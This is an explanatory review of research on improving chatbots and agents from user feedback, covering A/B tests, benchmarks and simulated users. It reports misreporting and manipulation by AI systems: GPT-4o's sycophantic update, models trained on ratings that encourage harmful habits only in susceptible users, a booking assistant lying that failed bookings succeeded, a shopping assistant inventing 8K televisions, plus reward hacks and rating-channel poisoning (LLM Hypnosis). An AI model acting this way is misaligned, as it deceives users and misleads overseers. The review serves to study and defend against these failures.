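In a ten-week A/B test with 34,849 US advertisers, the click rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama than with a model trained to imitate good ads (about 3.3% versus 3.1%). The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.03), but the standard error that Jiang and colleagues report implies a 95% confidence interval from below 1% to about 13% for the relative increase. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more ad variations, which suggests that they liked what it wrote.

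AdLlama learned from a single batch of historical data, most of it presumably written by people, and not from the results of its own ads. Jiang and colleagues propose learning from those results as a next step. They used clicks because purchases were too rare to give a clear signal, so the experiment doesn't show whether the new texts led to more purchases.

### What outsiders cannot check

None of these companies has released the user data behind its results. Outside researchers can try similar methods on other data, but they can't repeat the original experiments or test whether a simpler method would have worked equally well.

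The published figures are also incomplete. Meta redacted the numbers in its chart comparing predicted and actual hearts, so readers can't see whether one or two unusual versions produced most of the correlation. With only ten versions, a correlation of 0.95 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.80 to 0.99. Cursor gives percentage changes without the starting rates. In the main text of *CharacterFlywheel*, wrongful refusals of public users' requests fall from over 20% to under 5%, but in the appendix they fall from 48.8% to 20.4%. The two sets of figures may come from different tests, but only Meta could confirm that.

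Failures are harder to find in these companies' reports than successes. GitHub, unusually, reports that it tested nearly thirty models over one summer without finding a replacement for the one in service. Cursor presents its two reward hacks as examples, but doesn't report what other hacks it found or how many of the updates it makes every five hours failed the automated tests. Meta reports that seven of the eight models it released were successes, but this count leaves out the candidates it rejected before release.

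The largest gap in these reports is long-term effects. Meta's researchers recognise that a chatbot that says goodbye early might earn more hearts this week but have fewer conversations next month. Code still in place after a day may contain a fault that somebody has to fix a year later. Meta tested each character chatbot model for a week against the one in service at the time. Multiplying the eight changes in breadth gives a total increase of about 21%, which is accurate only if every gain lasted beyond its test. To check this, Meta would have had to keep some users on the original model throughout, and its report mentions no such group.

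## What goes wrong when a service is optimised on user feedback?

Cursor's broken commands and Meta's early goodbyes showed up in the companies' own statistics. Other failures are harder to detect, because users may give a service good ratings while it gets worse. A model can learn to please people instead of helping them, or to behave badly only with those who reward it. A few malicious users can use the rating buttons to teach the model falsehoods, and repeated updates can gradually weaken skills the model already had.

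### Pleasing people instead of helping them

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o days after releasing it. The update had made the model markedly more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The model also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, it wrote that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including fresher data, a different use of memory and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI believed that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that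 the ratings probably made matters worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It hasn't published a test of the same update without the ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on people's preferences has this effect. Take a question that contains a false belief, and let p be the probability that the original model agrees with it. Training usually maximises a reward r while keeping the model close to its starting point. In the ideal case, this multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where β sets how hard the training pushes, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The new probability of agreeing is

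p·m₁ / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over answers that agree with the user, and m₀ is its average over answers that correct the user. If m₁ is twice m₀, a model that agreed 30% of the time will agree 46% of the time after training. A model that almost never agreed will barely change.

Shapira's team tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a user's wrong suggestion to factual questions. For each question, public reward models scored 64 answers that agreed with the suggestion and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the team had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others.

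The theory applies to paid annotators too, but Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is stronger when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. Someone who holds a false belief is likely to prefer an answer that repeats it. They haven't tested this conjecture, but it matters a lot for live services, where users nearly always rate answers to their own questions.

Real ratings give some support to the concern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search more than 500,000 rated Claude conversations for ones that could leave the user with false beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. Conversations with moderate or severe signs of any of these problems had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users seemed to have actually adopted a false belief.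 The share was well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that didn't reflect their own values, often because they had come to regret it. Ratings can therefore miss harm that users haven't noticed.

These results don't show that users would have disliked a more careful answer, because nobody offered them one. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. The researchers also tested one of Anthropic's own reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and found that selecting for high scores did little to change the rate of potentially distorting responses. Raw thumbs ratings may therefore be a riskier reward than a model trained on broader judgements.

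### Why OpenAI's tests missed the problem

OpenAI's automated test results generally looked good, but none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy. The small group of users in the A/B test liked the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' positive reactions.

The A/B test was a poor check on this update because it also counted thumbs ratings, which biased the result towards a model trained to earn more of them.

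A/B tests can also push a model towards pleasing people, even when its training uses no ratings. A forum post, *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them*, compares such testing to a step of reinforcement learning. If a company keeps only the updates that bring users back more often, its model will drift towards whatever brings them back, even if the engineers intended something else.

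According to The Decoder's summary of a *New York Times* investigation, daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success for ChatGPT. The newspaper identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot. These cases can't establish what caused the crises. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was receiving emails about troubling conversations by March 2025, so the April update can't be the whole explanation.

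OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B results look good, to take testers' impressions more seriously, and to give long-term satisfaction more weight. It also proposed testing some models with volunteers before release.

Shapira's team suggest changing the reward itself, by subtracting a penalty whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. If agreement has the advantage, the smallest penalty that prevents an increase is

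λ = (1/β) · log(m₁/m₀)

In the example above, this would bring the rate of agreement back from 46% to 30%. The team proved that this changes the trained model as little as possible, but didn't train a model with it. A provider would also need software that can recognise agreement and false beliefs, and false beliefs are hard to recognise in exactly the cases where the model is uncertain.

### Exploiting susceptible users

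Most users would probably give negative feedback on bad advice, but a model that can tell users apart may learn to give such advice only to those who wouldn't. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in four settings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. The model talked to people struggling with bad habits, tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed, advised people considering something risky, and answered political questions.

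In each round of training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct held thousands of conversations with another language model, which played the user and rated its answers from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on both groups, and started the next round with the updated version. When every simulated user rewarded harmful answers, the model learned to give them within a few rounds, despite its earlier safety training.

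They then made only some of the users in the bad-habits setting susceptible. Each user came with a short background note, much like a chatbot's memory of past conversations, and the notes for susceptible users described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else sensible advice. In another version, half the users were susceptible and the notes differed only in the person's favourite colour. The model learned to use that difference too, so it can target susceptible users without understanding vulnerability, as long as something in the notes predicts how they will react.

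Averages can easily hide such behaviour. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

Two safeguards had disappointing results. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to stop the harmful behaviour but improved the model's test scores, which could give a provider false confidence. Using an LLM judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying that a booking had succeeded and began talking users out of making one.

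Williams and colleagues aimed to show that this behaviour can emerge and did not try to estimate how often it would. They chose settings where they expected problems and wrote the instructions that determined what the simulated users rewarded. In the advice setting, simulated users who took the harmful action always had a good experience afterwards, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic. Real users also give ratings far less often than the researchers assumed.

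Sharma's team later found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 Claude conversations. That is below 2%, but it counts conversations rather than people, and vulnerable people don't necessarily reward bad advice. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments in which people recruited in the United States, Britain and India discussed public policy, finance and health with a model. The researchers measured the model's use of manipulative tactics and changes in participants' beliefs and behaviour. Such experiments can show whether a finished model manipulates people, but neither study tests whether training on ratings taught a model to treat susceptible users worse.

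### Manipulating the feedback channel

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that providers can't safely assume a few malicious ratings will disappear among millions of honest ones. In the experiments, someone who could only write prompts and click the rating buttons could change how a model answered everybody once the provider had trained on the ratings. The changes included false statements of fact and less secure code.

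The number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share of the total. They all pushed the model in the same direction, and the researchers suggest that ordinary ratings, which concern unrelated subjects, did little to counter them. A large service therefore can't rely on its size for protection. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a provider checking only such scores would probably miss the damage.

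The experiments used small open models, and most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions. When the models had to answer in their own words, planting false facts was much harder, though the effect on code remained strong. Hillel and colleagues couldn't test the safeguards of commercial services, but they contacted major providers about the problem.

One defence against trolls is to judge each user's whole record before trusting any single rating, as the BlenderBot team did. A provider could also limit each account's influence on an update, which differential privacy does as a side effect, but this wouldn't stop somebody with many accounts.

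### Slow decay under nightly updates

A model can get worse even when no one acts in bad faith. Kongsilp ran 127 simulated "lives", each following one small model through up to a year of nightly retraining. In most of them, a model with 0.6 billion parameters handled 30 shopping requests a day in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Each night, a small adapter was trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted, and the model was then tested on 50 other shopping tasks and scored from 0 to 100.

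Kongsilp compared five judges, which differed in what they knew about each attempt:

| What decided whether an attempt became a lesson | Average exam score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63.2 |
| The simulated user's verdict, read without error | 41.6 |
| The model's own opinion of its work | 27.0 |
| The model's own opinion after reading the user's words | 23.1 |
| A separate model that read the user's reaction | 39.7, 22.5 and 45.1 (three versions) |
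| No learning, for comparison | 14.2 |

The three scores for the separate model come from later experiments, and the last two versions interacted with a simulated user who behaved more realistically. The models that judged themselves looked promising for a week, averaging 55 and 45 on day 7, but then declined. In a year-long test of self-judging models that also read the user's words, the average peaked at 52 around day 6 and ended at 5. A model that learned from true outcomes scored 61 after the same year.

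The second version of the separate judge scored polite resignation as success. In one case, a shopper wanted loafers for under $60, and the model bought nothing. The shopper wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The judge gave this its highest score, so the model learned from the failed attempt. Three of the five lives with this judge learned from between one and three such failures on their first night, fell to between 0 and 3 by the next day, and never recovered. The other two reached 55 and 57.

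Kongsilp's third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, it misclassified 1.0% of polite complaints and resignations as successes, compared with 15.8% for the second version. Four of its five lives scored between 53 and 60 on day 14. But clear verdicts were rare, so these four learned from only about two attempts a day. By day 60, their scores had fallen to between 9 and 22. Few of their lessons were failures, and Kongsilp doesn't know why the scores fell.

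Across 97 lives, those with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to score lower on the day 14 exam. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that a larger share of failures always went with a lower score. This overstates the effect of bad lessons, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from. The correlation weakens to −0.61 without the lives that learned from true outcomes.

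The first night gives better evidence because all the models started from about the same level. Of the 20 lives that used a separate judge, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended at 3 or below. Of the other thirteen, only one ended below 28, and it had never learned anything.

These numbers do not apply directly to a commercial chatbot. The models had only 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, all the users were simulated, and there were so few lessons at the start that a single bad one could dominate a night's training. In the shop, the models learned little beyond completing a purchase, and "collapse" meant that they stopped buying. The true-outcome condition also differed in not allowing second attempts at failed tasks, which may explain part of its lead.

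### When the user cannot see the result

Even if a service interprets users' reactions perfectly, it can't learn from them what the users don't know. For example, a bookkeeper's corrected formula might silently skip dates stored as text. The total may still look plausible, so the bookkeeper may sincerely give the wrong answer a thumbs-up.

Kongsilp tested this situation with τ²-bench, a simulation of customer service for airlines, shops and phone companies. The customer, played by Gemini 3 Flash, can read the conversation but not the database where the agent makes changes. One customer asked to cancel all upcoming flights, thanked the agent warmly and left, although the agent hadn't completed the task. The judge interpreted such thanks correctly, so 80% of the lessons came from failed tasks for which the customer had thanked the agent.

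The three larger models that learned from customers' thanks went from completing 23% of the exam tasks to 4% in 30 days. Models of the same size that learned from true outcomes also fell, from 23% to 13%, so bad lessons were not the only cause. The models that learned from true outcomes got most of their lessons from airline tasks, and they improved slightly on those while getting worse at the others. The two groups differed most on airline tasks, where the models that learned from true outcomes finished at 35% and those that learned from thanks finished at 2%.

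A model can also learn to exploit what users can't see, as the booking assistant did when it lied about its failures. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained a shopping assistant on ratings that a simulated customer gave straight after the conversation. Satisfaction rose throughout training, while the value of the purchases fell until customers would, on average, have been better off buying nothing. When a customer wanted an 8K television and none on offer had that resolution, the assistant claimed that two did.

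Liang and colleagues propose asking for the rating after showing the rater a simulation of what happened next. The customer learns that the television isn't 8K and rates the advice accordingly. The simulation doesn't depend on the assistant's claims, so exaggerating doesn't improve the assistant's rating, even if the simulation is sometimes wrong. With this change, satisfaction and the value of the purchases rose together. However, a fault that will surface in a program next year is harder to simulate than a television's resolution.

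A live service can sometimes wait for the real outcome. Kongsilp suggests learning from a user's verdict only when the user could check the result, combining such verdicts with verified outcomes, and watching for later actions such as a returned item or a cancelled booking. The provider may never see these actions if they happen in another company's system.

### Which of these failures require real logs?

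Feedback poisoning is the easiest problem to study without real interaction logs. Researchers can write the poisoned feedback themselves and train an open model on it, although only a provider can check whether its own defences work. Simulations also work well for studying decay because they supply the true outcome, which most real logs lack. But only real logs linked to outcomes, such as whether a flight was cancelled, can show how often customers thank a service for a task it hasn't done.

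The other two failures depend more on how real people behave. Researchers can use public reward models to show that agreeing with the user sometimes raises the reward, but they need ratings from a service's own users to measure how strongly those users reward agreement, and most public chat logs leave ratings out. Exploitation of susceptible users is even harder to study from outside. Simulations have shown that it can happen, but finding it in a live service would require comparing how the service treated such users before and after an update, and their conversations are among the most dangerous to publish. Sharma's team released the prompts they used to classify conversations, so other providers could run the same analysis on their own logs and publish only the results.

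## Can simulated users stand in for real ones?

MemoryBench tests whether a service can learn from user feedback, using a language model in place of real users. The model reads the service's answers and reacts to them. This lets anyone run the experiment, but the results apply to real services only as far as the simulated reactions resemble real ones.

### How MemoryBench works

Ai and colleagues drew about 20,000 cases from 11 existing datasets in English and Chinese. The tasks include answering questions about television scripts, drafting court judgments, writing stories and turning scientific papers into news reports. They grouped the tasks by subject (legal, academic or general) and by whether the input and output are long or short, divided at 600 tokens. For the main experiments, they sampled up to 250 cases from each dataset and split them 4:1. They gave the system feedback on the larger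 part and tested it on the rest, so it couldn't succeed just by memorizing corrected answers.

On most tasks, Qwen3-32B plays the user. Its prompt describes a person, such as a science journalist, their expertise, and what they look for in an answer. The prompt also includes the marking criteria or a reference answer. The simulated user critiques the service's answer and either ends the conversation or sends another message, for up to three turns. For questions about long conversations and television scripts, a program instead compares the service's answer with the correct one.

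Button and behavioural feedback come from a formula. Each answer gets a satisfaction score S from 1 to 10, and for most datasets the chance of a like is

P(like | S) = c / (1 + e^(−1.5(S − 7.5)))

where c, about 0.086, makes likes as common overall as the team wants them to be. An answer that scores 9 has a 7.7% chance of a like, and one that scores 5 has a 0.2% chance. A similar curve running the other way produces dislikes. Together, likes and dislikes cover 6.5% of answers, a rate taken from the BlenderBot 3 demonstration, and 86% of them are likes, as in a study of ChatGPT. The rate may be too high for other services, since users of Ai2's research tools rated fewer than 2% of reports.

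When a task requires a long answer, the simulated user is four times as likely to copy the answer as to like it. When a task requires a short answer, the simulated user never copies it, so the simulation can't reproduce cases like the bookkeeper copying the spreadsheet formula.

### What the memory systems learned

The main experiments used verbal feedback and compared three published memory systems with a plain search through past conversations. A-Mem writes linked notes, Mem0 extracts facts and revises them as new ones arrive, and MemoryOS sorts material into short-, medium- and long-term storage. All of them used Qwen3-8B to write the answers. The scores below range from 0 to 100, and those for plain search are from the version that retrieves whole conversations by similarity of meaning.

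| System | General | Academic | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 65.2 | 71.5 | 46.4 |
| Plain search | 65.8 | 71.9 | 48.1 |
| A-Mem | 62.4 | 71.1 | 46.8 |
| Mem0 | not completed | 69.7 | 44.5 |
| MemoryOS | 58.9 | 62.1 | 42.9 |

None of the three memory systems beat the plain search in any subject area. MemoryOS did beat it by about one and a half points on tasks with short inputs, so Ai and colleagues say only that no memory system was consistently better.

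The table also shows that no kind of memory helped much. In the detailed results, systems with memory outperformed the model without it in only 12 of 47 comparisons, although Ai and colleagues write that they mostly did better. Many of the differences are too small to trust. The test sets for the three television shows have 17 questions each, so one answer changes a score by almost six points.

Ai and colleagues think the memory systems struggled because their designers built them to recall facts from long conversations. But a note that the bookkeeper complained about a formula helps with the next formula only if the system works out what to do differently. In one legal test about whether a court could try one of its own judges, Mem0 retrieved notes about other defendants and wrongly concluded that the court could.

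Speed was another problem. When the team tried to store the scripts of *The Office* in Mem0, each entry took more than 20 minutes towards the end, and they stopped the run after 12 hours.

The team also tried changing the weights by training a small adapter on a few hundred first answers that the simulated user had liked. This raised the legal score from 46.4 to 48.3 and the academic score from 71.5 to 71.9, gains about the same size as those from the plain search.

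### How realistic the simulated feedback is

To compare their simulated feedback with human writing, Ai and colleagues hired professional annotators to write feedback on 200 tasks. They then asked nine people, mostly students, to choose between the human and simulated versions.

| Question | Simulated version chosen | Agreement between judges (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Which sounds more natural? | 50.0% | 0.09 |
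| Which is more relevant? | 59.5% | 0.38 |
| Which is more like a real user's feedback overall? | 59.0% | 0.27 |

The judges couldn't tell which version sounded more natural. They agreed more often on relevance, where they tended to prefer the simulated version. The team counts this as a success because its standard required the simulated version to win at least half the time or the judges to disagree. But simulated feedback that was more useful than anything real users write would also meet that standard. The human versions were also a poor substitute for real feedback, because annotators wrote them on request about tasks that weren't their own.

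A bigger difference is that the simulated user has reference material, which Ai and colleagues say lets it "act as an oracle". A bookkeeper who asks a chatbot for a formula usually doesn't already have the correct one. The simulated user can therefore complain about mistakes that a real user would miss, and it is less likely to complain about something that was right.

Taking the reference material away would create another problem. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that language models are unreliable judges of answers they couldn't have written themselves. The smaller of their two models also struggled to prefer the corrected version when it judged its own work. Without the answer, a simulated user's mistakes would come from a language model's poor judgment rather than from mechanically checking responses against a reference.

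The simulator's instructions also remove some realistic behaviour. They include the line "DO NOT REPEAT QUESTIONS OR REQUESTS", but repeating or rephrasing a request is one of the four kinds of dissatisfaction that Liu's team looked for in real conversations. A method that learned to treat a repeated question as a complaint would gain nothing from that ability on MemoryBench.

Ai and colleagues also tested whether the feedback was useful by having the model answer the same question again after the conversation. Scores rose on most datasets. On one set of creative writing tasks they rose from 5.3 to 6.7 out of 10, but the model without memory had already scored 6.7 on a sample of the same tasks in the main experiment. The paper doesn't explain why the model's first answers were so much worse in this test, and the gap is too large to be explained by the choice of sample. Some of the apparent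 benefit of feedback may therefore come from an unusually low starting point.

The team checked its results with a different simulator, Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, and the memory systems ranked in much the same order on the legal tasks. It also added random errors to the satisfaction scores. Neither check rules out a bias that language models share, and the team acknowledges that its simulation may introduce systematic biases.

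These weaknesses are more reason to doubt good results on MemoryBench than bad ones. If a memory system can't learn from a user who always knows the right answer, it will probably do no better with people who are vague or mistaken. But a method that succeeds on MemoryBench may still fail with real users. This is a concern for UNO, the method that turns complaints into rules, because all its published gains come from MemoryBench's simulated feedback.

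### Other sources of feedback

Most other benchmarks of learning from experience avoid the problem by leaving users out. *Continual Learning Bench* has six tasks, in areas such as disease forecasting, poker and software engineering. Each is a sequence of problems that share hidden structure. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews with obscure table names, where prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and earns a higher score for using fewer. Halfway through, a migration renames the tables, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. Feedback, such as error messages and scores, comes from the environment.

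To separate learning from ability, the benchmark runs each system twice, once with its experience carried forward and once with everything erased between problems. It then calculates

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 25%, because it improved by 15 of the 60 points available.

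The highest gain, 25.4%, came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history left in the prompt. With GPT-5.4, the same approach gained 20.1%. ACE, a system that maintains a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% with GPT-5.4 and cost more than three times as much as leaving the history in place. Mem0 gained 20.2%, so plain context doesn't beat every memory system, contrary to the common summary. The sequences were short, at 90 problems or fewer for the tasks described here. A service with years of conversations couldn't fit them all into a prompt.

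Even the best system missed most of the available improvement. In a talk in August 2026, Parth Asawa, who leads *Continual Learning Bench*, described an agent predicting sales of bed frames. The agent made a much lower forecast after being told its first was too high, then went back to the first number when told the new one was too low. Asawa hopes to add personalisation tasks, but called user simulation "notoriously hard".

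*Continual Learning Exam* uses tasks that are closer to office work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each with five levels, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. An evaluation agent marks each submission against criteria that the professionals wrote. In one version of the exam, an agent that fails a level receives a diagnosis and can try once more. The diagnosis and second attempt together raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 systems, though part of that gain comes from the second attempt alone. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of levels and finished all five in 23.3% of tasks.

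Such feedback is more like an examiner's report than a customer's complaint. *Learning on the Job* deliberately uses similar feedback, which a program generates without error, to test whether this kind of signal is enough to learn from before anyone adds noise. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) lists the same mixture of benchmarks, with simulated feedback for MemoryBench and verified tasks for SkillLearnBench. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* tests how well systems absorb news, software changes and personal histories, which is a different problem from learning from users' reactions.

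ExpectBench is the closest thing to a benchmark built on real feedback. In *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) extracted 34,876 expectations from what WildChat users wrote after receiving an answer. Each of the benchmark's 12,000 cases pairs a request with the expectations its user later revealed, about three on average. The bookkeeper's complaint, for example, might yield the expectations that the formula should count later dates and use semicolons. GPT-4o then scores how well a new answer meets each expectation, from 1 to 5. In a sample of 283, its scores closely tracked those of human annotators.

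The best of the six models tested, GPT-4o itself, averaged 2.72. These models are old or small, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones. A model can also score low because it lacks information, as with the bookkeeper's semicolons. ExpectBench measures how well a model anticipates such wishes, but it doesn't test whether a service improves as reactions accumulate, although half the cases are available for training.

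| Benchmark | Tasks | Source of feedback | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemoryBench | about 20,000 cases from 11 datasets | simulated user with reference material | memory systems don't consistently beat plain search |
| *Continual Learning Bench* | six sequences of related problems | the environment | highest gain is 25.4% |
| *Continual Learning Exam* | 120 workplace tasks with five levels each | an agent applying experts' criteria | best system passes 47.7% of levels |
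| ExpectBench | 12,000 requests from WildChat | real follow-up messages, used as marking criteria | best of six models averages 2.72 out of 5 |

None of these benchmarks combines real reactions with learning over time.

### Simulated customers against people

In September 2025, *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* described direct comparisons between simulated and human users as scarce. The most detailed comparison since then is *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles requests from airline and shop customers, normally played by a language model. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators, using GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout.

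To compare a habit, such as politeness, the team takes its rate among simulated customers, m, and among people, h, and calculates

100 × 2·min(m, h) / (m + h)

which is 100 when the rates match. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, for a score of 48. Short messages made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's and 29.0% of people's, for a score of 7. An overall index averages results for four kinds of behaviour with two other measures: how closely the agent's success rate matches its rate with people, and how closely the simulator's ratings match theirs. People scored 92.7 when the team compared them with other people. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

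Simulated customers were easier to serve than real ones. They tended to give their name, email address and order number all at once, whereas a person might only say that they wanted to return something. They also complained less when things went wrong. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people, but up to 77.8% with simulators. A few models trained specially to imitate people were harder to serve, but apparently because they played the role badly, with one sometimes introducing itself as the customer service agent.

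The simulators' ratings were also inaccurate. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale, and its overall rating was too high by 18%. A service that learned from these ratings would get high scores for conversations that people found mechanical. But GPT-5.1 rated task completion slightly lower than people did, so subtracting a fixed amount from every rating wouldn't fix the problem.

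Zhou and colleagues also criticize τ-bench's automatic marking, which checks whether the database ends up in the expected state. People judged that 70.6% of the conversations it failed were successful, and that 33% of those it passed were unsuccessful or only partly successful. The first figure is hard to interpret. Some of these conversations may have been failed wrongly, because τ-bench has known marking errors and an agent can sometimes solve a problem in an unexpected way. In others, the marking may have been right and the customer may have believed an agent that hadn't done what it promised, as in Kongsilp's experiments.

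Better instructions didn't easily close the gap. When the team told GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in the study, some of its habits became more like theirs, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a sample of 50 tasks. Choosing a more capable model wasn't a reliable fix either, because general ability was a poor predictor of realism outside the GPT family.

The people in this study were paid to play customers, following written instructions about flights they weren't going to take. They were mostly English speakers in the United States. Real customers with a cancelled holiday might be angrier, so the study may understate the gap between simulated and real users.

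An average can also hide differences between people. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compares the whole range of behaviour among real and simulated users, and cites earlier findings that simulators obscure differences between demographic groups. A simulator could match the typical user exactly and still never produce the rare user who gives a thumbs-up to dangerous advice.

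### Training with a simulated user

Cursor trains on live use partly because, as Jackson and colleagues argue, any model of the user brings its own errors into training.

*UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports more encouraging results for simulation. The researchers built eight environments in which a language model plays the user while fixed rules decide whether the agent has succeeded. In one, the agent books travel for a user whose preferences it has to discover. The researchers first trained small Qwen3 models to imitate examples from GPT-4o, then used reinforcement learning with Qwen3-32B as the user. The 4-billion-parameter model's score for travel booking rose from 0.14 to 0.51.

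They then tested the trained models with people, on two guessing games. In one, the model asks questions to work out what the user is thinking of, and its score was higher with people than with GPT-4o as the user:

| Trained model | With GPT-4o as the user | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56% | 78% |

The game has 41 puzzles, so one model solved seven more of them with people and the other solved nine more. This game wasn't part of the training. In the game used for training, the model uncovers the hidden twist in a story, and the smaller model's score rose from 0.18 to 0.30.

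People helped because they treated the game as a joint effort. They volunteered hints, such as that an event had happened not very long ago, while GPT-4o mostly answered "yes", "no" or "maybe". In customer service, however, it was the simulators that gave too much information unprompted. Researchers therefore can't assume that simulated users consistently make tasks easier or harder.

Qian and colleagues also report results with people only for trained models, so it's unclear whether the training worked. An untrained model might have gained just as much from the hints. The results do show that models trained with a simulated user could still work with real ones, at least in two games with clear rules and cooperative players.

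Simulation also permits experiments that nobody could run on real customers. Kongsilp followed models through a year of nightly retraining, and Williams's team created users who rewarded harmful advice. Both studies aimed to discover how training can fail, so the simulated users only had to be realistic enough to make the failure possible.

### Search engines and simulated clicks

Web search researchers faced a similar shortage. For years, they developed methods for learning from clicks mainly on simulated data, because few companies published large search logs after AOL's release in 2006. When Baidu, China's largest search engine, released a large set of real clicks, outsiders could check whether the methods worked.

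The main problem with clicks is position bias. People read search results from the top, so a mediocre first result can attract more clicks than an excellent fifth one. A simple model says that a click requires two things:

P(click) = P(user looks at the result) × P(result seems relevant)

Suppose result A is in first place and gets 30 clicks per 100 searches, while result B is in fifth place and gets 12. If everybody looks at the first result but only 20% of people look at the fifth, the corrected rates are 30 / 1.0 = 30 clicks per 100 views for A and 12 / 0.2 = 60 for B. B gets twice as many clicks per view as A, even though A gets more clicks in total.

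This correction uses the same idea as dividing by the serving probability, since both give more weight to reactions that the old system made unlikely. A search engine can estimate how likely people are to look at each position by occasionally swapping results and measuring how clicks change.

In *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2017) tested this correction on a dataset in which experts had judged each result's relevance. They simulated the clicks, assuming that users were less likely to look at results further down the page and usually clicked on relevant ones. The correction produced much better rankings than the raw clicks did. They also tried it on a live search engine for scientific papers, with good results, but much of the later research relied on simulated clicks alone.

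Such a test can be misleading because the simulation and the method share an assumption. If simulated users click according to the formula above, a correction derived from that formula should work. But real people might also click because a title is striking, or skip a relevant result because its summary already answers their question.

*A Large Scale Search Dataset for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (Zou, Mao and colleagues, 2022) describes a Baidu dataset of 1.2 billion search sessions. The dataset records the position of each result, the clicks and how long people stayed. Experts also judged the results of 7,008 queries. Baidu replaced the words with private codes, so researchers could train on the text but not read it.

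Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) tested the standard corrections on this data in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*. The corrections reliably improved click prediction but didn't consistently produce rankings that agreed better with the experts. Outcomes also varied greatly with the training objective and the features describing each result. Whether a method looked successful could therefore depend on whether the researcher measured clicks or expert judgements.

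The corrections may still work. Users and experts may want different things, so a ranking could serve users better while moving away from the experts' judgements. Only an A/B test on Baidu could settle this. But years of simulated experiments had not revealed the problem, because simulations generate clicks from the expert judgements, so the two can't conflict in this way.

### How far the comparison carries over to conversations

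MemoryBench's button feedback has the same structure as simulated clicks. It converts a quality score into likes, so a like is always evidence of a good answer, apart from random noise. Real users, however, gave Meta's chatbot hearts for saying goodbye too early. In MemoryBench, a premature goodbye would get a low satisfaction score and hardly any likes. A training method could therefore perform perfectly on MemoryBench's simulated likes and still fail on Meta's real hearts.

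The analogy with clicks is weaker for verbal feedback. A click contains almost no information beyond the choice itself, while a complaint that a formula has a comparison backwards can be checked against the formula. If a simulated complaint is correct, a system can learn the same thing from it as from a real one, whatever its tone. Simulated users are therefore more credible for testing whether a system can apply a correction than for predicting how often people will complain, which mistakes they will notice or what will please them.

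In other ways, conversations are harder to simulate than searches. A search engine shows a list of results, and researchers can model how people read down it. A chatbot usually gives one answer, and the user's reaction depends on everything that came before, including their mood and what they already know. Search researchers also had expert judgements to compare with the clicks. For many requests to a chatbot, such as help with a difficult email, only the person who asked knows whether the answer was good.

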